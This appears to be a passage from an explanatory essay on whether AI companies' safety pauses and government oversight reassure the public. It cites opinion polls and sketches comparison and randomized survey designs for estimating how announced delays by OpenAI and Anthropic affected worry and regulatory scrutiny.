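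Government measures might reassure people more than company promises do. In the Verasight survey, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagreed with AI companies over safety, and only 16% would leave the decision to the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards. A weak law or a superficial official inspection could therefore do more to end public scrutiny too early than a company's promise could. Trust in government also has limits, since 67% of adults disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

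Public distrust also does not prevent scrutiny from ending too early if officials are reassured, as they may have been in the 33/50 programme. An AI regulator could likewise decide that a company with outside evaluators needs less attention.

Distrust does harm too, because people who dismiss every promise will dismiss the good ones. If a company gets no credit for a real safety measure, it has less reason to pay for the next one.

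### A better comparison than dates

Even a sharp drop in concern right after one of these announcements could have had another cause, such as the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which came after some of the companies' measures and before others.

Pollsters could do better by asking about two companies at once. Suppose that they had asked every week how worried people were about Anthropic's models and about those of a company that announced no delay. If worry about Anthropic fell from 60% to 54% after 30 November and worry about the other company fell from 60% to 58%, the estimated effect of the delay would be:

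(54 − 60) − (58 − 60) = −4 percentage points

The second bracket removes changes that affected both companies, such as an election pushing AI out of the news. The estimate would still be wrong if people took Anthropic's delay as a sign that the whole industry was being careful, because worry about the other company would then fall for the same reason. It would also be wrong if some other news affected only Anthropic. Pollsters could avoid both problems by reminding a random half of respondents about the delay before asking the question, since other news would reach both halves equally.

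Researchers can compare companies that acted at different times, since they cannot run a randomized experiment on the country's regulators and reporters. OpenAI announced its first pause in August, and Anthropic announced its training delay at the end of November. For each company, researchers could count the official requests for information, hearings and published outside tests every month. If scrutiny of OpenAI fell relative to scrutiny of Anthropic after August, and the reverse happened after November, a single outside event could hardly explain both changes.
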